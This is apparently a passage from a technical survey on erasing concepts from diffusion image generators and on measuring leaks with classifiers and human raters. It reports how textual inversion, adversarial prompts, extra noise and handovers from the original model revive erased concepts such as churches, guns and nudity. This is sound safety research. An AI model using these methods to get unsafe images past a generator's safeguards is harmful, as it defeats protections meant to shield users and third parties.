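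$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z, c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z)]$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose the original model predicts 0.20 at some position without a prompt and 0.24 for "church". With $\eta = 1$, the edited model learns to predict 0.16 for "church". At a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined value is 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.04 = −0.10, compared with 0.50 from the original model. A prompt for a church therefore steers the picture away from churches. The ESD-u version of ESD retrains the denoiser's weights generally, while ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers.

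UCE calculates new cross-attention matrices that give "church" keys and values close to the anchor's, while changing the keys and values of a list of other concepts as little as possible.

The choice of anchor affects both terms of the objective. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased each concept with seven different anchors. Synonyms did little damage to other concepts but erased the target poorly. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as an empty prompt. A close relative that is not a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer, preserved other concepts best. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, found a similar pattern in a controlled test on ten concepts: anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least, while distant ones suppressed it more but did the most damage to other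 concepts.

It is hard to judge in advance whether an anchor is too close to the erased concept. Bui and colleagues' method, AGE, searches a word list for suitable anchors during erasure. With a list written by ChatGPT, the anchors for "church" included "chapel" and "shrine", and the model kept generating churches. Across the five objects in that test, a classifier included the erased object in its top five guesses for 58% of images, compared with 7% when the list contained ImageNet classes.

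### What a few prompts leave open

The training objective covers only the prompts included in it. On the path from a barn to a church, it has a term for the church, and one for the barn if barns are on the list of things to preserve, but none for the weights in between. Let $s(t)$ be how strongly the edited model draws a church at weight $t$, where $t = 0$ is the barn and $t = 1$ is the church. Perfect training gives $s(0) = 0$ and $s(1) = 0$. Both $s(t) = 0$ and $s(t) = 4t(1-t)$ satisfy these conditions and have the same training loss, but the second rises to 1 halfway along the path.

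What happens in between therefore depends on how the edit generalizes. For UCE, one can work this out under ideal conditions. Keys and values are linear functions of the embedding, as He and colleagues' proof used, and UCE changes only the matrices. Call the old matrix $W$ and the new one $W'$. If the edit is exact, then $W'e_0 = We_0$ for the barn and $W'e_1 = We_a$ for the church, where $e_a$ is the anchor's embedding. For a blend this gives

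$$W'[(1-t)e_0 + te_1] = (1-t)We_0 + tWe_a = W[(1-t)e_0 + te_a]$$

If UCE matched "church" to "anchor" exactly, the edited model would treat a blend of barn and church as the original model treats a blend of barn and anchor. No church should then appear unless the original model produces one from the blend of barn and anchor. In practice, the edit is a compromise between many concepts, and the embedding of "church" changes with the rest of the sentence, so the match is never exact for all 77 rows. Even with an exact match, the argument applies only to lines between prompts that UCE has matched, and an embedding found by a search may not lie on any of them.

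ESD retrains a nonlinear network, so there is no such formula for it, and its effect on other concepts has to be measured. Bui and colleagues erased concepts one at a time and checked how well the model still drew each of 25 concepts, using 500 pictures per concept. Erasing a concept mostly damaged related ones. For example, erasing the English springer made the model worse at drawing other dogs but hardly affected trucks or trombones. The two exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small bell tower), which the original model already drew poorly and which got worse whichever concept was erased.

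Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used typed prompts to measure how far six erasure methods extend to variants of the erased concept. They described 79 everyday objects in 64 ways each by varying size, colour and material, from "car" to "small red wooden car". After erasure, a classifier still found the target in 23 to 34% of the pictures generated from prompts for the target and its variants, compared with 93% for the original model. The further a description was from the erased one, the more often the object came back. In one example, all the methods removed "a bird", but "a red bird" still produced birds.

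Erasing a whole category worked much worse. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92 to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. In seven of the eleven categories, the rate stayed above 80% for every method. (The researchers count eight, but three methods reduced the rate for electronic goods to slightly below 80%.) Erasure worked best for indoor objects, where the rate fell to 57 to 62%. An edit that starts from the word "vehicle" evidently does not cover specific vehicles such as cars and buses.

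The edits also harmed concepts they should have preserved. The original model drew these correctly in 92% of pictures and the edited models in only 53 to 67%, with the largest drops for concepts closest to the erased one. After "blue couch" was erased, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair. Attributes also moved to the wrong object. If the erased concept was a wooden bench and the prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model might draw a wooden bird. Across such prompts, the other object took on the erased object's attribute in 52 to 61% of pictures, compared with 35% before erasure.

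So suppression fades unevenly with distance from the erased prompt. On a path from the church to the barn, the church itself also fades. A leak can occur only where suppression has weakened but enough of the church remains to appear in the picture. In the noun-pair count on an unedited model, a weight of 0.4 was enough for most nouns to appear, so such a point on the path is possible, but the count doesn't show that it exists.

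### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an edited model can stop generating a concept. In avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still generate it. In destruction, the model can no longer generate the concept even when guided toward it. Testing with a plain prompt doesn't show which has happened, because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture of something either way, as it does even for a string of random letters.

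They therefore tested their 13 concepts (ten objects and three painters' styles) on edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several independent ways. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they used four methods:

- **RECE** repeats a calculation like UCE's, each time removing embeddings that would bring the concept back.
- **STEREO** first searches for prompts that revive the concept, then trains the model against them.
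- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training in reverse on 500 pictures of the concept, so that the denoiser gets worse at them.
- **Task vector** trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights 1.75 times as far in the opposite direction.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column gives the percentage for concepts that should have survived, so higher is better there.

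| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | Adversarial prompt | Extra noise | Original model draws first 5 steps | Original model draws first 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
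| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With a plain prompt, all seven erasure methods appear to work, and their results differ by less than five percentage points. With textual inversion, the results range from 0.6% to 71.2%. The results for UCE and ESD-x are consistent with the model avoiding the concept, and those for gradient ascent are consistent with the concept being destroyed.

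The methods that resist inversion also damage the model. With STEREO, inversion raises accuracy on erased concepts only from 0.0% to 6.3%, but accuracy on unrelated concepts is 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. The unrelated concepts were the other 12 on the list, so an unedited model should score about 78% on them too. A model edited with STEREO therefore loses roughly a third of its ability to draw unrelated concepts. Some of STEREO's resistance may come from this general damage, since a model that often fails to draw a golf ball will also fail to draw an erased one. But that can't explain much of the gap between 6.3% and 71.2%.

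The adversarial prompts came from an automatic search for wording that revives the concept. This search is more restricted than textual inversion, which can use any word vector, and it usually revived the concept less often. RECE looks robust to the adversarial prompts, at 7.2%, but weak under textual inversion, at 58.2%, so a developer who tested only the prompts would overestimate its robustness.

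The extra-noise test adds more random noise than usual after each denoising step, so that the picture can move further from its normal course, and does not require a search for a new input. The researchers made 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept, which gives the test an advantage over a single picture from a plain prompt. Still, an ordinary sampling procedure that adds a standard amount of noise already brought the concept back in 13% of cases for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. In some cases, extra noise brought back a church where inversion and adversarial prompts had both failed, including on models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for how noise could reach traces of the concept in the model, but the argument assumes that those traces remain, so it is not evidence that they do.

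In another test, the models had to fill in a white square in the middle of a picture of the concept. The classifier recognized the concept in 62 to 69% of the completed pictures, compared with 78% for the original model. These percentages are weak evidence because the square covered only a fifth of the picture and the classifier saw the rest as well. CLIP scores for the filled-in part alone are more useful. They ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the original model. Although the task-vector model resisted inversion well, it scored 25.9 and filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

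Finally, Lu and colleagues tracked what replaced the concept as they increased the strength of each edit. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to settle on one nearby substitute, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied images, like those from a blank prompt. This would be expected if gradient ascent and the task vector had removed the concept but left the guidance towards the concept's region intact, while ESD had removed the guidance. They concede that an avoidance method can also produce a consistent substitute, so this test is weaker evidence than the others.

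The two types are a useful simplification, but few of the methods fit either one perfectly. ESD-u falls between them on most tests, and STEREO appears to destroy a concept until the model is given a partly drawn picture. The averages also hide differences between concepts and set-ups. After UCE had erased churches, Zhu still found them in 85.9% of pictures, compared with 4.4% here.

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) later found the same pattern for a single object, the garbage truck, in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*. UCE went from 0% with a plain prompt to 92% under an inversion-based attack, ESD from 3% to 94%, and STEREO from 0% to 10%. Their own method, PARSE, reached 9% and barely reduced the quality of ordinary pictures. PARSE removes the target's directions from the cross-attention values and protects the directions of other concepts. It finds the target's directions by textual inversion,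 so an attack of the same kind is a relatively easy test for it.

### When the original model starts the picture

For two columns of the table, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. With STEREO, the concept appeared in 3.2% of images when the original model ran five steps and 21.2% when it ran ten. With UCE, the concept appeared in 42.7% and 62.1% of images, respectively.

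This resembles an interpolation path, except that the number of steps done by the original model varies instead of the prompt. If the original model does none of the 50 steps, the picture comes entirely from the edited model, and if it does all of them, the picture comes entirely from the original. The settings in between form a graded series from safe to unsafe. STEREO's results were 0.0, 3.2 and 21.2% for 0, 5 and 10 steps, which shows that a safeguard can work at the safe end of such a series and still fail partway along it.

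But the series mixes two models rather than two prompts, much as *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* mixed model weights, so the edited model never receives an in-between embedding. It gets a latent that already contains the rough outline of a church, because the early steps largely settle the composition. The test therefore shows whether the edited model will finish a church that another model began. With a blended prompt, the edited model would have to begin the church itself. A model edited with STEREO could be poor at removing a half-drawn steeple and still never start one. The handover also requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has that copy could use it to generate the whole picture.

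### Training on more than one prompt

If edits fail because they cover too few prompts, one remedy is to cover more. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and all 63 of its described variants at once, couches still appeared. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better. Three papers from 2026 try to cover the surroundings of a concept more systematically.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, come closest to interpolation, because their method, TICoE, trains on blended embeddings. For "church", a language model writes a set of descriptions such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church". At each training step, the method draws random weights and forms

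$$e_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

where the $e_i$ are the embeddings of the descriptions. Such a weighted average is called a convex combination, and it always lies between the original points. The model then learns to suppress $e_c$ with ESD's formula. A second component adds pictures of the concept, so that the edit does not rest on wording alone.

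In a test that erased "gun", adversarial prompts brought the concept back in 2% of cases, compared with 20% for ESD and 36% for UCE. The rate was 38% without the blended embeddings and 16% without the second component, so both parts seem to matter. The edit had little effect on neighbouring concepts. The model still drew a camera in 92.1% of pictures, compared with 92.5% before the edit and 68.3% with ESD. Pictures matched ordinary prompts slightly less well than with UCE (0.304 against 0.312). The 2% may be partly luck. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that there were about 50 test prompts and that only one attack succeeded. Versions that differed only in the number of descriptions had rates between 12% and 26%.

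Every prompt in these blends names the target. If a single number measured how churchlike an embedding is, the descriptions might score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and a barn 0. All the training blends would then score between 0.8 and 1.0, but a barn-and-church blend at $t = 0.4$ would score at most 0.4. The method also adds a little random noise to its blends, which widens the training range somewhat.

AEGIS is based on the observation that a single word represents a concept poorly. Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how much the denoiser's predictions changed for related terms. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but little for three other terms, including "erotic". AEGIS therefore replaces the fixed word in ESD's formula with an embedding that it optimizes throughout training. It searches for an embedding to which the original model responds much as both the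 original and edited models respond to the erased prompt. Li and colleagues argue that this embedding is nearer the centre of the concept. A separate mechanism limits how far the weights move from their original values.

For churches, AEGIS clearly resisted adversarial prompts better than ESD and STEREO. One type of prompt succeeded in 6% of cases against AEGIS, compared with 60% against ESD and 28% against STEREO. A second type succeeded in 28% of cases against AEGIS, compared with 70% against ESD and 42% against STEREO. AEGIS made ordinary pictures somewhat less like real photographs, raising the measured distance between them from 16.7 for the unedited model to 19.1, but ESD and STEREO did worse, at about 21. The protection also depends on the model, since the two attacks succeeded in 16% and 34% of cases on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

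*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. For sexual content, it trains on 250 pairs of prompts, each with an explicit prompt and an anchor prompt that describes the same scene without the explicit part. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify token vectors by which kind of prompt they came from. The encoder is trained to prevent the discriminator from telling them apart, while keeping the anchor prompts close to their old embeddings.

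The authors support this with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the share of pictures that show the concept when prompts ask for it, and $R_a$ the share for anchor prompts, both after the edit. Then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

where $d$ measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of embedding, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If $R_a$ is 1% and $d$ is 0.1, at most 6% of the pictures can show the concept. The bound needs a rich enough family of classifiers, though, and the experiments estimated $d$ with a linear one, which may miss differences that the denoiser can use. It is also a statement about two collections of typed prompts, and a blend belongs to neither.

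On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA reduced the average success rate of three sets of adversarial prompts from 92.6% to 1.1%, while ESD reduced it to 32.6%. TEA's training took about five seconds on this model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer design that the older methods mostly don't support, TEA reduced the success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. The score for how well pictures match ordinary prompts also fell, from 31.5 to 30.7 on the older model and from 32.3 to 31.1 on the newer one. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, TEA and ESD changed pictures prompted with his name equally, but TEA changed pictures in other artists' styles less.

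Like Hu and colleagues' retrained encoder, TEA protects only prompts that pass through the new encoder. If the new encoder produces both endpoints of a path, the church endpoint should already resemble its anchor, which would probably remove most of the danger from the blends too. Farashah and colleagues did not test this.

### From erased models to blended prompts

As of early December 2026, there is no known test of an erased model on blends of the target and a neutral prompt, so any conclusion about such blends from these studies is an inference. AGE uses blends for its anchors and TICoE uses them for its targets, but neither measures what an edited model generates from them.

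Bui and colleagues published a few series of blended pictures to illustrate their anchors, apparently made with the unedited model. The pictures changed gradually from an English springer to a church, but switched abruptly from the springer to a Border collie between weights of 0.4 and 0.5. There is only one series for each pair, but they suggest that the result on an erased model could also depend heavily on which two concepts are blended.

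The high rates under textual inversion show that some input revives the erased concept, but not that a path between two prompts will reach it. A search that takes thousands of steps can find a rare point, whereas a path from a barn to a church is a single line through a space with 59,136 dimensions. The failures with typed prompts are more worrying. If erasing "bird" leaves "red bird" intact, the suppressed region can be so narrow that adding one adjective is enough to leave it, and blending prompts might do the same. But blending weakens the bird concept, whereas "red bird" still states it in full.

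The way each method works suggests what a path test might find. A model edited by gradient ascent should show few churches at any weight, but it should also draw many other things badly. By the linear argument, UCE should show no peak in the middle, provided that the edit works at the church prompt itself. PARSE should behave similarly, because it removes fixed directions from the cross-attention values, and a blend of two values without those directions does not contain them either. ESD-u is the most interesting candidate because its church rate at the plain prompt is only 1.0%, yet the concept often survives elsewhere in the model, and nothing in its training constrains its output at intermediate interpolation weights. If such a model drew churches often at a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 but rarely at 1, the edit would have removed the prompt's effect without removing the concept.

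## Detecting leakage with image classifiers and human raters

A path test with 11 weights, ten noise samples per weight and 100 prompt pairs produces 11,000 pictures, which a detector must sort by whether they show the blocked concept. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless picture in twenty, a safeguard that never leaks will appear to leak 5% of the time. Testers therefore need to know the detector's error rates to interpret its counts.

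### Kinds of automatic detector

An object classifier, trained on labelled photographs, divides its confidence among a fixed list of categories, so a higher share for one leaves less for the others. Suppose a blended picture gets a raw score of 3 for "barn" and 2 for "church". If all other categories receive almost no probability, the softmax turns these scores into 73% barn and 27% church. A tester who counts only the top category records no church, but one who accepts any of the top five, as Bui and colleagues did when testing models with erased concepts, records one.

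CLIP-based detectors compare the picture's CLIP vector with other fixed vectors. The noun-pair study and the 2022 Stable Diffusion checker both used vectors that CLIP computed from ordinary text. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes two variants that need some training. Q16 compares the picture's vector with two optimized vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative. NSFW_Detector feeds the CLIP vector to a small trained component. Text-based CLIP detectors can be used to detect anything that can be named, but all of these detectors rely on a single vector to summarise the whole picture.

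Nudity detectors are more specialised. NudeNet, the most common in this research, was trained on labelled real images and can identify individual body parts, but it does not detect blood or weapons. *InGuard* points out that the common detectors have different target labels, so testing for gore or a protected character requires a separate evaluation or a retrained detector.

A multimodal model, which is a language model that also accepts images, can act as a judge. Testers give it the picture and a written definition of what to look for. This is the most flexible option, but the result depends on the instructions. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the same images with three different prompts and measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the detector flags):

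$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score was 0.61 when they simply asked whether the image was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 when the prompt included their definitions.

### Thresholds and rare leaks

Most detectors produce a score, and a threshold turns it into a yes or no. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

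Suppose 200 of 10,000 pictures, or 2%, show the blocked concept. The detector catches 80% of these, or 160, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490. Only about a quarter of the 650 flagged pictures are real leaks. With a stricter threshold, it might catch 50% of the leaks and wrongly flag 0.5% of the other pictures, giving 149 flags, 100 of them real. With a looser one, it might catch 95% and wrongly flag 20%, giving 2,150 flags, 190 of them real.

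An operator who wants to block as much as possible may prefer the looser threshold. Someone who only wants to measure the leak rate can work with any of the three, as long as both error rates are known. Let $f$ be the share of pictures flagged, $\pi$ the true share of leaks, $s$ the share of leaks that the detector catches and $a$ its false-alarm rate. Then

$$f = s\pi + a(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

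In the example this gives (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

When leaks are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected leak rate. Suppose the 5% came from 15 false alarms on 300 harmless pictures. The real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. At 3%, the 650 flags imply a true leak rate of 4.5%. At 8%, the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could account for every flag. Testing 5,000 harmless pictures would narrow the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate to about ±0.6 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a leak rate of 2% from zero.

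Misses are harder to measure. In the example, the detector missed 40 leaks among 9,350 unflagged pictures, so a person who checked 500 of those pictures at random would find only about two. Testers can instead run the detector on pictures known to contain the concept, such as those an unfiltered model makes at $t = 1$. But a clear church is probably easier to recognise than a half-formed one, so this test may understate how often the detector misses leaks.

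The same errors compress the curve along a path, so this detector's flag rate rises only from 5% to 80% as the true rate rises from 0 to 100%. Half the pictures therefore show the concept at the weight where the flag rate is 42.5%, not 50%. This assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same all along the path.

### Why blended images are hard

Blended images can mix features that detectors learned separately. For example, photographs of barns mostly show wide doors and no tower, while photographs of churches show steeples and arched windows. A picture with barn doors under a steeple is unlike most of the detector's training images, so the score it receives depends on how the detector extrapolates.

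A detector can look for both the calf and the cave in the noun-pair study's image of a calf in a cave. The spider with an armoured body is harder to detect as a blend because it has only some features of each of the two things combined.

Suppose the detector catches only 50% of the churches in the middle of the path and wrongly flags 10% of the other pictures there. If 40% of the pictures at some weight in that region show a church, the detector flags 26% of them all. Testers who correct this figure with the error rates for ordinary pictures (80% of churches caught, 5% of other pictures wrongly flagged) get 28%. The church would seem to emerge later along the path than it does, and the safeguard would look better than it is. To avoid this, people need to label a sample of pictures from each part of the path.

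Some experimental evidence suggests that an unfamiliar look alone causes detectors to make errors. Qu and colleagues took 40 real images of sex or violence that three detectors had correctly recognised. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into an oil painting at six strengths, and also rearranged each into grids of smaller tiles. After discarding those whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The detectors generally recognised fewer images as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid grew larger. The test was small and changed only the images' appearance, whereas blending prompts can also change what the picture shows.

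### Audits of unsafe-image classifiers

None of the published audits described here used images from blended prompts, but they show how much a detector's errors vary with the images it classifies.

For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues collected images from LAION-5B and from Lexica, the site that also supplied the I2P prompts. Three of the researchers labelled them by hand, leaving 10,146 images, about 40% of them unsafe, in 11 categories. Eight classifiers judged the images. They did best on sexual and shocking content, with average F1 scores close to 0.8, but averaged below 0.5 on hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V had the highest overall F1 score, 0.71. Researchers who test safeguards often combine Q16 with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. This combination scored 0.67 on the categories it covers.

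GPT-4V missed 14% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones in that category, while Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. The safe images came from searches for hateful content, so many were probably borderline. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary pictures, but a path test also produces many borderline images.

Several detectors did worse on AI-made images. The 2022 Stable Diffusion checker's F1 score for sexual content fell from 0.83 on web images to 0.73 on images from Lexica. A classifier trained only on AI-made images did better on AI-made images, scoring 0.82 on them and 0.69 on web images. This suggests that part of the difference comes from the training data.

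False alarms also depend on who is in the picture. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three detectors on photographs they assumed were harmless, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. The worst was a CLIP-based classifier that LAION supplied with its LAION-5B dataset. On one set of photographs from the web, it flagged 18.5% of those showing women and 0.7% of those showing men. Among 11,685 pictures without people, it flagged one. Some of the flagged photographs may have been suggestive, but most showed women playing sports, eating, posing for the camera or doing other everyday things. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the classifier usually highlighted the women's faces.

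With this detector, a path from "a man reading" to "a woman reading" could seem to become less safe even if every picture on it were harmless. Testers who corrected for false alarms using only pictures of men would then report a leak that did not exist. If a blend also changes who appears in the picture, testers need to run the detector on more than the safe prompt. They also need a control path that makes the same change without moving towards the blocked concept.

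The Stable Diffusion checker showed a much smaller difference between women and men (5.5% against 4.1%). Unlike the other two detectors, it flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts. It also flagged 9.1% of pictures of children, compared with 4.0% for adults. Leu and colleagues could not explain why children triggered false alarms more often. For this checker, part of the reason could be that it applies lower thresholds when a picture resembles one of the "special care" concepts.

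Some distinctions may not be visible in the picture. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that three classifiers could not reliably separate artistic from pornographic nudity using visual information alone, even after further training.

More recent detectors do better on familiar categories. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three detectors on 400 generated images that two people had labelled safe or unsafe. Moderation API, a moderation service, matched their agreed labels for 89.2% of the images, an older research classifier for 73.5%, and the 2022 checker for 59.0%. These figures combine misses and false alarms, so they cannot be used to correct a leak rate. Multimodal models can still miss many images in unfamiliar contexts. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini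 misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual content in a large synthetic test set.

The most recent audit, *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead covers pictures that are harmful because of what they make possible, such as a forged record or a cheerful poster with dangerous medical advice. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested detectors on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same types. The table gives the results in per cent.

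| Detector | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0 | 0 |
| Shieldstral | 44.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8 | 0 |

In the last row, GPT-5.4 checks separate conditions for each type of harmful use: whether the relevant content is present, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the picture supports it. It then looks for context that makes the picture harmless, such as a warning. These separate checks caught far more images than a single question about safety. GPT-5.4 had helped write the benchmark's prompts, which may have made its task easier.

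Zero false alarms among 200 images is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. If 2% of 10,000 images were leaks, the best method would catch about 182 of the 200, but a 1.5% false-alarm rate would add 147 false alarms, so almost half of its flags could be wrong.

As its two rows show, Llama Guard 4 caught roughly three times the share of harmful images when it was given the prompt, but a blended embedding has no corresponding prompt. Testers could supply the two endpoint prompts instead, but the unsafe one might bias the detector towards finding the unsafe concept in every picture. Accuracy figures for detectors that use the prompt therefore probably overstate their accuracy on blends.

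### When the harm lies in the combination

Detectors that search for one forbidden feature at a time can miss harm that arises from a combination. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, tested this with sets of individually harmless images that suggest something harmful when seen together. They had a language model split a description of a harmful scene into separate harmless pictures, then generated most of these with Qwen-Image and FLUX.1. Their test data had 287 unsafe sets and 287 safe ones.

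Commercial moderation services accept only one image at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single image. With joined images, Alibaba's service detected 10% of the unsafe sets, Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model, detected 9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, detected 71%. The table compares results for joined and separate images, in per cent, for the models that accept both. MiShield is the researchers' own detector, an eight-billion-parameter model they trained on other sets from the same collection.

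| Model | Unsafe sets caught, joined | Safe sets passed, joined | Unsafe sets caught, separate | Safe sets passed, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 9 | 99 | 6 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59 | 90 | 76 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 91 | 94 | 67 |
| MiShield | 70 | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 90 | 86 | 81 |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most unsafe sets when it received the images separately, but it also flagged a third of the safe ones. Its improvement over joined images therefore comes partly from flagging more sets overall. With separate images, GPT-5.4 caught more unsafe sets and flagged fewer safe ones, which suggests that joining the images made them harder for it to interpret.

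The labels may favour some of the models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all gave the same answer, the researchers automatically used it as the label, and people reviewed sets on which the models disagreed. A mistake shared by all three models could therefore be recorded as the correct answer.

The remaining errors included both false positives and false negatives. MiShield interpreted green metal objects in a crate of straw as a landmine, and it mistook a set of pictures about packaging drugs for one about sweets. Similarly, a blended picture may contain a combination that looks suspicious by accident, or a harmful one that looks ordinary. The experiment does not measure how often this happens with blends, because it used sets of intact pictures, while a blend is a single picture with mixed features.

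### Stopping before the picture is finished

A detector that works during denoising can save most of the computing time by stopping an unsafe picture before it is finished. Li and colleagues use the denoiser's activations to decide after step 15 of 50 whether to block a request. Stopping there cut computing time by 61 to 72% on the five generators they tested. On SDXL, for example, a blocked request took 1.9 seconds instead of 6.6.

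Most nudity and violence inputs can be detected even earlier. At a fixed 5% false-alarm rate, activations from step 5 alone were enough to detect 88% of nudity inputs and 85% of violence inputs. Across both types, the detection rate was 92.2% using step 15 alone and 94.5% using steps 5, 10 and 15 together.

For actual use, Li and colleagues set the threshold with 200 harmless prompts that the detector had not seen in training. They compare the score of each new input with the scores of these prompts and calculate

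$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless prompts with at least this score}}{201}$$

The system blocks the image if $p$ is at most 0.075, meaning that no more than 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored at least as high. This keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 7.5%, provided that new harmless inputs are statistically similar to those 200 prompts.

That condition may not hold for interpolation, because harmless blends may differ systematically from harmless typed prompts. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to them. Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones already cause more false alarms on some models. On 1,600 such prompts from OVERT, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, even though the researchers had adapted the detector with 200 other prompts from the same benchmark.

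Early interception is also a safeguard, but it cannot replace checking finished pictures in a leak test, because the detector classifies inputs rather than pictures. At step 15 the composition is mostly in place, but a concept that depends on a small detail, such as a cross on a roof, may not yet be recognisable.

*InGuard* describes FlowGuard, which inspects a rough decoding of the unfinished latent. Its decision is therefore based on something closer to the final image, but it also needs testing on interpolated prompts.

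### Designing a human rating

Human labels are the standard against which researchers measure detectors, so mistakes by the raters also distort the detectors' apparent error rates.

Raters should see the pictures in random order, preferably mixed with pictures from many other paths so that they cannot reconstruct any one series. Someone who watches a barn change step by step into a church may still call a picture a barn when someone watching the series in reverse would call it a church. Raters should also not know the interpolation weight, the prompts or whether a safeguard was active. A simple question, such as "Does this picture show a church?", with an option for "cannot tell", is enough for most purposes.

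The prompt can influence raters as much as it influences detectors. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, three multimodal models, given the prompt and the intended type of harm, scored how harmful each picture was from 1 to 5. On 300 pictures, their scores closely followed the average of three human raters, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94, which shows that automatic judges can replace people for that task. In a path test, however, the same information would reveal which concept to look for and which end of the path the picture might come from.

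Each picture needs several raters, and testers should report how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater finds a church in 10 of 100 pictures, but only five of these are the same pictures. They agree on 90% of the pictures, but if each had picked 10 at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Raw agreement is especially misleading when leaks are rare, because the raters agree on all the obviously harmless pictures.

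The two annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached a kappa of 0.79. In UnsafeBench, Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.47. The values are not directly comparable because the studies used different images and definitions, but both show that human raters are not perfectly consistent with one another.

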